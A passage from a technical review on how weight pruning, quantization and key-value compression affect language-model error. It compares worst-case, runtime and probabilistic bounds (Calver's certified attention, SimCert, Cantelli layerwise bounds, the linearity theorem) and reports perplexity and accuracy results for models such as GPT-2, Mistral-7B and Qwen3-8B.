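| 20% | 128 | 3,262 | 37 |
| 10% | 64 | 302,833 | 44 |
| 5% | 32 | 459,927 | 42 |
| 1% | 4 | 196,429 | 30 |

The effect of compression depends heavily on which layer is compressed. At layer 3, the model still worked even under the harshest settings. GPT-2 Medium showed the same pattern. Its perplexity was about 315,000 when Basu compressed this matrix in layer 0, compared with 21 in layer 1. Basu's explanation is that token vectors at first only identify tokens, and the first feed-forward block builds the features that every later layer needs.

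Keeping 1% of the weights did less harm than keeping 5% in both layers. A badly distorted matrix may add something large and wrong to the output, while a matrix with almost no weights left adds almost nothing that depends on the input. A bound based on the norm of ΔW would normally be larger for 1% than for 5%.

(Basu contrasts the GPT-2 result with Mistral-7B, a larger model in which removing 90% of one layer's weights raised perplexity by at most 40, and calls GPT-2 Small 11,600 times as sensitive. This treats the 5% as the share of weights removed, when the settings in the table show that it is the share kept. GPT-2's matrix was compressed more heavily than Mistral's layer.)

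These failures limit how small a valid bound can be. If no logit changes by more than ε, the logarithm of any token's probability changes by at most 2ε, for the same reason as in the margin condition. Going from a perplexity of 23 to 460,000 lowers the average log-probability of the correct token by 9.9. At least one logit must therefore have changed by almost 5 at some position, so no valid bound for that compression can be smaller. At the other extreme, Chen and colleagues measured an average log-probability drop of only 0.02 to 0.04 for four-bit rounding of Qwen3-32B.

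Basu also removed half of the weights throughout six models.

| Model | Parameters | Transitions where relative error shrinks | Largest ρ | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 100% | 0.96 | 120 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 91% | 2.05 | 122 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 71% | 1.31 | 58 |
| LFM2 | 2.6 billion | 66% | 1.12 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 55% | 1.14 | 11 |
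| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 51% | 1.33 | 42,922 |

In one of the milder failures, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 51.8% on a test with two possible answers per question, which is barely better than chance.

Basu concludes from such results that shrinking relative error is necessary for surviving compression but not sufficient. The table supports the claim that it is not sufficient, since relative error shrank at every transition in GPT-2 Small and the model still became 120 times worse. The table doesn't support the claim that it is necessary, since LFM2, a hybrid of convolution and attention layers, and Mistral-7B survived best even though relative error grew at a third or more of their transitions. ρ describes a small disturbance in a model with intact weights, so it may have little to do with what happens when half the weights are missing.

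The numbers are high partly because the pruning method was crude. It is a simplified version of Wanda, a common method that chooses which weights to remove based on their size and the size of the inputs they multiply in sample text. The simplified version uses no sample text. When Basu pruned half of every W_up matrix in GPT-2 Small, perplexity rose by 438 with the simplified version and by 5.4 with the version that uses inputs. In another test of GPT-2 Small, on one short passage, removing half the weights without regard to the inputs raised perplexity from 15.7 to 407, while Wanda raised it to 35. The 43,000-fold collapse of Qwen3-8B came from the simplified version, so it is weak evidence of what careful pruning would do to that model.

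The effect of quantization also depends on the method. At three bits per weight, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B kept 38% of its above-chance accuracy with plain rounding, 83% with GPTQ, and 91% with SpQR, which stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision. GPTQ and SpQR use sample text to steer the weight error away from directions that real inputs tend to take, which a worst-case bound does not take into account.

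## Guarantees for one run or with a stated probability

A worst-case bound has to cover inputs that no text will ever produce, and those inputs account for much of its size. A weaker guarantee can give a smaller bound, either by covering only the input the model is processing or by allowing the bound to fail with a small, stated probability.

### Certifying attention while the model runs

*Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) bounds the error from compressing keys and values, not weights, at every step of text generation. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and in Llama 3.1 8B they take up about 17 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. Calver's system keeps 8-bit keys and 4-bit values on the graphics processor and the 16-bit originals in ordinary memory.

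For each head and each new token, the system limits how far the head's output can be from the output it would get with the originals. Rounding moves entry c of a stored key by at most half a step s_c, so no attention score changes by more than

η = (|q₁|s₁ + |q₂|s₂ + …)/(2√dₕ).

This uses the actual query q rather than the largest possible one, and η is typically about 0.18. If all the keys stayed rounded, the bound for a single attention layer would allow an output error of 0.18V, where V is the length of the longest value vector.

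To reduce this, the system makes a quick pass with the 8-bit keys, finds the blocks of 16 tokens that receive the most attention, and fetches their original keys. It aims to cover 99.5% of the attention this way. If the remaining blocks have an estimated share α, the certificate is

2V·α·e^(2η)·(e^(2η) − 1) + Σ_b p_b·v_b.

The first term bounds the error from rounding the keys, and its factor e^(2η) allows for error in the estimate of α. With α = 0.5% and η = 0.18, this term is 0.006V, about 29 times smaller than 0.18V. The second term bounds the error from the values, where p_b is block b's share of the attention and v_b is the largest error of any value vector in the block, which the system records when it stores the block. Because the shares sum to one, this term never exceeds the largest error of any value vector, however long the text is.

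If its checks fail, the system fetches more original keys, then original values, and finally recomputes a head or a whole layer with the originals. Every output therefore either comes with a bound or is exact relative to the stored originals. But the bound can be large. At 64,000 tokens, the largest key term before any recomputation was 13.6. Calver infers that recomputation replaced the outputs that had such large bounds, but the system did not log the bounds of the outputs it returned. The rule for recomputing a head compares block rankings and ignores the size of the bound, so some large bounds may have remained.

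### Small steps that add up

Calver's system preserved accuracy well on long texts. In a test with ten facts hidden in 64,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66% with both the original store and Calver's system. With the same rounding but no checks or fetched originals, the model scored 5%. Generating a token took 2.7 to 4.8 times as long with Calver's system as with the original store.

At 8,000 tokens, however, average accuracy on seven retrieval and tracking tasks fell 6.9 points, from 90.8% to 83.9%. The losses were in tasks that require exact content, such as following the values of variables. Fetching more original keys didn't help, but replacing the 4-bit values with 16-bit ones cut the loss to 0.4 points. Yet the value term had stayed at or below 0.05 for every head.

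Calver concludes that a small error at each step does not guarantee a small total error, because the errors build up across 32 layers and many generated tokens until they change a close decision. The experiment identifies the values as the cause but doesn't trace the build-up directly.

The certificate cannot limit this build-up because it only compares a head's output with what the same query would produce from the stored originals. After the first layer, the query already contains errors from earlier layers, and so do the originals that the model stored in earlier steps. The certificate therefore limits the new error at each block in the error recursion, but not the amplification of inherited error. A bound on the logits would still need the amplification factors that made the whole-network proofs useless.

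### What would carry over to weight errors

Running both models gives the exact error for any one text, so a runtime certificate for weights is worthwhile only if it takes much less work than that. Calver's system saves memory traffic because attention concentrates on a few tokens, and the system can fetch the original data for only those tokens. This usually isn't possible with a feed-forward matrix, because every token uses all of it and falling back to the original would mean loading the whole matrix.

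The formula for η also gets looser as vectors get longer, because it adds up the absolute errors of all the entries and ignores cancellation. Using the √(3d) ratio from the row of 4,096 weights, this loosens it by a factor of about 20 for a 128-entry query and 111 for 4,096 entries.

The output matrix is a better candidate. Like attention, it scores one vector against many rows, and only the highest scores matter. A logit's change is at most the length of its row's weight error times the length of the input vector. For the row of 4,096 weights between −0.1 and 0.1, 8-bit rounding gives a limit of about 0.93. A token whose compressed logit is more than twice that limit, or 1.86, below the top one therefore can't have the highest original logit. A system could fetch the original rows for the few remaining tokens, recompute their logits and find the original top token exactly for that input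 vector. With 4-bit rounding, the limit is about 15.8, so the system would have to recompute far more logits.

### Bernstein's inequality and random inputs

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) allows a bound to fail for a small share of inputs. It fixes the original and compressed networks and treats the input as random, drawing each varying entry independently, for example uniformly, from a range around a reference input. The certificate guarantees that the outputs differ by at most ε with probability at least γ.

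Like *ReluDiff* and *NeuroDiff*, SimCert tracks the difference between the networks, replacing pruned neurons with zeros. This gives lower and upper bounds on the output difference that are linear functions of the input. Each bound is a sum of independent random terms, which usually cancel in part.

Bernstein's inequality turns this into a probability. It limits how often a bounded random quantity Z rises far above its average μ, and the limit is stricter when Z varies little:

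P(Z − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)),

where σ² is the variance of Z and M its largest possible distance from μ. An earlier tool, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only the range of each term and in effect assumes the largest variance that the range allows. A uniform variable has a third of that variance. For the same linear functions, Bernstein's inequality can therefore reduce t by a factor of at most √3, or 1.73.

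The measured gains fit this limit. On two digit classifiers with layers of 1,024 neurons and 15 pixels allowed to vary, SimCert's certified radius (the largest range of input changes it could cover) was 44% to 64% larger than PROVEN's, depending on the network and γ. Li and colleagues also tested SimCert on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and on pruned image classifiers with five layers of 2,048 neurons. The table shows the certified radii for the pruned classifiers with 30 pixels allowed to vary.

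| Share pruned | Allowed difference ε | Every input | 99.99% of inputs, Hoeffding | 99.99% of inputs, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Allowing the guarantee to fail for 0.01% of the inputs enlarges the radius by only 9% to 20%, probably because the method uses probability only at the last step. The two linear functions must still be valid bounds for every input in the region, so they contain all the slack from the ReLU approximations.

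The inequality can further loosen the guarantee. In an example by Li and colleagues with a single input, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a probability of 0.139 and Bernstein's guarantees 0.236, while calculating it directly from the same two linear functions gives 0.78. The tool does not support transformers, which Li and colleagues leave to future work.

### Cantelli's inequality at every layer

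Houache, Traonmilin and Aujol (2026), in *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization*, treat the error recursion probabilistically. They replace each operator norm with the factor by which a layer actually stretches the error for a given input, similar to the propagation gains measured in language models. The weights are fixed and the inputs are drawn at random from a data distribution, so each factor has a mean and a variance.

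Cantelli's inequality needs nothing else. It states that a random quantity Z with mean μ and variance σ² rarely exceeds its mean by many standard deviations:

P(Z − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

Z is at most μ + σ√((1 − δ)/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The inequality doesn't require independence or a limited range, but it gives a loose bound for rare failures. At δ = 0.01%, the bound is 100 standard deviations above the mean, whereas fewer than 4 would be enough if Z were normally distributed.

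Houache and colleagues prove two bounds. The global bound combines the actual stretching factors into a total for each input, which is never smaller than the true output error. It then applies Cantelli's inequality once to that total. This bound covers self-attention without needing a Lipschitz constant. But calculating the factors requires running both networks, which also gives the true output error. Anyone who only wants a limit on the total error could apply Cantelli's inequality to it directly.

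The layerwise bound applies the inequality at every layer and adds up the probabilities of failure. This shows where errors arise but makes the bound grow quickly with depth. Suppose 96 layers share a total failure probability of 1% and the lengths of all the vectors are known for certain. Each layer then gets about 0.01%, which means 98 standard deviations. If the layers leave the size of an error unchanged on average, with a standard deviation of just 1%, the bound still nearly doubles at every layer. An error from the first layer grows by a factor of about 10²⁸ in the bound. (This version of the theorem excludes self-attention anyway.)

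Both theorems use the true means and variances. Houache and colleagues point out that estimates from a sample of inputs do not carry the same guarantee.

They use the analysis mainly to decide how many bits each layer should get. On DRUNet, an image denoiser with 33 million weights, their allocation averaged 4 bits and reached an image quality of 34.40 decibels, compared with 28.98 for 4 bits everywhere and 34.66 without quantization. The method also worked on a network that generates images. The main experiments measure image quality and speed, not the tightness of the bounds, so they don't show how much tighter the probabilistic bounds are than the worst-case ones.

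### The linearity theorem

The remaining result applies to language models directly, but it predicts an average instead of limiting an error. In Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, the randomness comes from the compression, and the text stays fixed. The theorem states that

expected perplexity ≈ original perplexity + Σ_l α_l·t_l².

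Here t_l² is the expected squared weight error of layer l divided by the squared size of its weights, and α_l measures the layer's sensitivity. The four-bit Qwen3-32B has a relative error of 9.5%, which gives t² = 0.009. The increase in perplexity is linear in t², so halving the weight error should cut the increase to a quarter.

The proof expands perplexity around the original weights. The term proportional to the weight error vanishes if those weights are at a local minimum of perplexity, where the slope is zero, or if the rounding errors average to zero. The next term depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The theorem assumes that the Hessian is approximately diagonal, with a single value for each layer, after scaling by layer size. This term then depends on the size of the weight error in each layer but not on its direction. The theorem drops all higher-order terms,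 which requires small errors and a perplexity function that is three times continuously differentiable.

These assumptions have been only partly tested. A trained model may be near a minimum of the loss on its training data but not on the text used to measure perplexity. Malinovskii and colleagues checked the Hessian only on small samples of weights from OPT-125M, a small language model, because the full Hessian for even one of its attention matrices has about 350 billion entries.

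The claim that the error's direction doesn't matter can't hold for every quantizer. On a given grid, rounding each weight to the nearest point produces the smallest possible weight error, so plain rounding would be the best method if the formula always held. But GPTQ, which uses sample text to control the error's direction, kept far more of Qwen3-8B's accuracy at three bits than plain rounding did. Malinovskii and colleagues say their theorem has no direct bearing on the layer-by-layer problem that methods like GPTQ solve. The formula is more plausible for errors in random directions, because only the average curvature then matters. Their own quantizer, HIGGS, makes the errors' directions more random by applying a random transform to the weights before rounding.

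In that setting, predicted and measured perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B were close above about three bits per weight and diverged below that. Malinovskii and colleagues estimated each α_l by adding random noise to one layer at a time, then used the formula to divide a budget of bits among the layers. At an average of 3.25 bits, this allocation gave a perplexity of 6.39, compared with 6.64 for their best uniform setting and 5.61 for the original model.

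### Inputs chosen to be bad

The four approaches differ in what they treat as random, and this determines which failures they leave out.

| Work | What is random | What the result describes | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calver | Nothing | Output error of one attention head at one step | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Li and colleagues | Independent input entries within a region | Share of inputs with an error of at most ε | Feed-forward networks |
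| Houache and colleagues | Inputs from a data distribution | Length of the output error | Image networks |
| Malinovskii and colleagues | The compression | Approximate average perplexity | Llama and Qwen models |

Allowing a small chance of failure over the roundings gives a much smaller error limit for the row of 4,096 weights. Assume again that the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, and that every input entry is +1 or −1. For one input chosen before the rounding, Bernstein's inequality limits the output error to 102 steps with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, compared with 2,048 steps in the worst case. On the four-bit grid from −0.1 to 0.1, this lowers the limit on a logit from 27 to 1.4, which is small enough to be useful. If the limit must hold for a million inputs, all chosen in advance, it rises only to 144 steps.

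But the weights are rounded only once, so someone who can see both the original and compressed weights can choose an input whose signs match the errors. The output will then be wrong by about 1,024 steps, ten times the limit for a single input. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which assumed that the input was chosen without knowledge of the errors. To cover every possible input, the proof would have to divide the one-in-a-million chance of failure among all 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ sign patterns. That raises the limit to about 1,950 steps, only slightly below the worst case. Rounding up or down at random would make the errors truly independent, but they would still be fixed once the model was finished.

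A probability over inputs avoids this problem because the weights are already fixed when the inputs arrive, but it depends on where the inputs come from. SimCert's independent, uniform entries describe text poorly because words in a text depend on one another. A distribution drawn from real text would be more accurate, but it can change, for example towards the mathematics problems whose inputs aligned most with the weight errors. Small probabilities also add up over a long text. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit, up to one in ten texts of 1,000 tokens could contain such a token.

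For inputs that one can sample, ordinary testing gives a guarantee of this kind. Suppose someone draws 30,000 texts independently from a distribution, runs the original and compressed models on each, and never sees a logit change by more than ε. Then, with 95% confidence, a logit changes by more than ε on fewer than one in 10,000 texts from that distribution. The test works for a transformer of any size and accounts for inherited error without amplification factors. SimCert's guarantee, unlike the test's, does not depend on which texts are drawn, but neither method limits the error on an input that someone has deliberately searched for. If the signs in the row of 4,096 weights are random, the worst pattern has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶, so no feasible sample would contain it.
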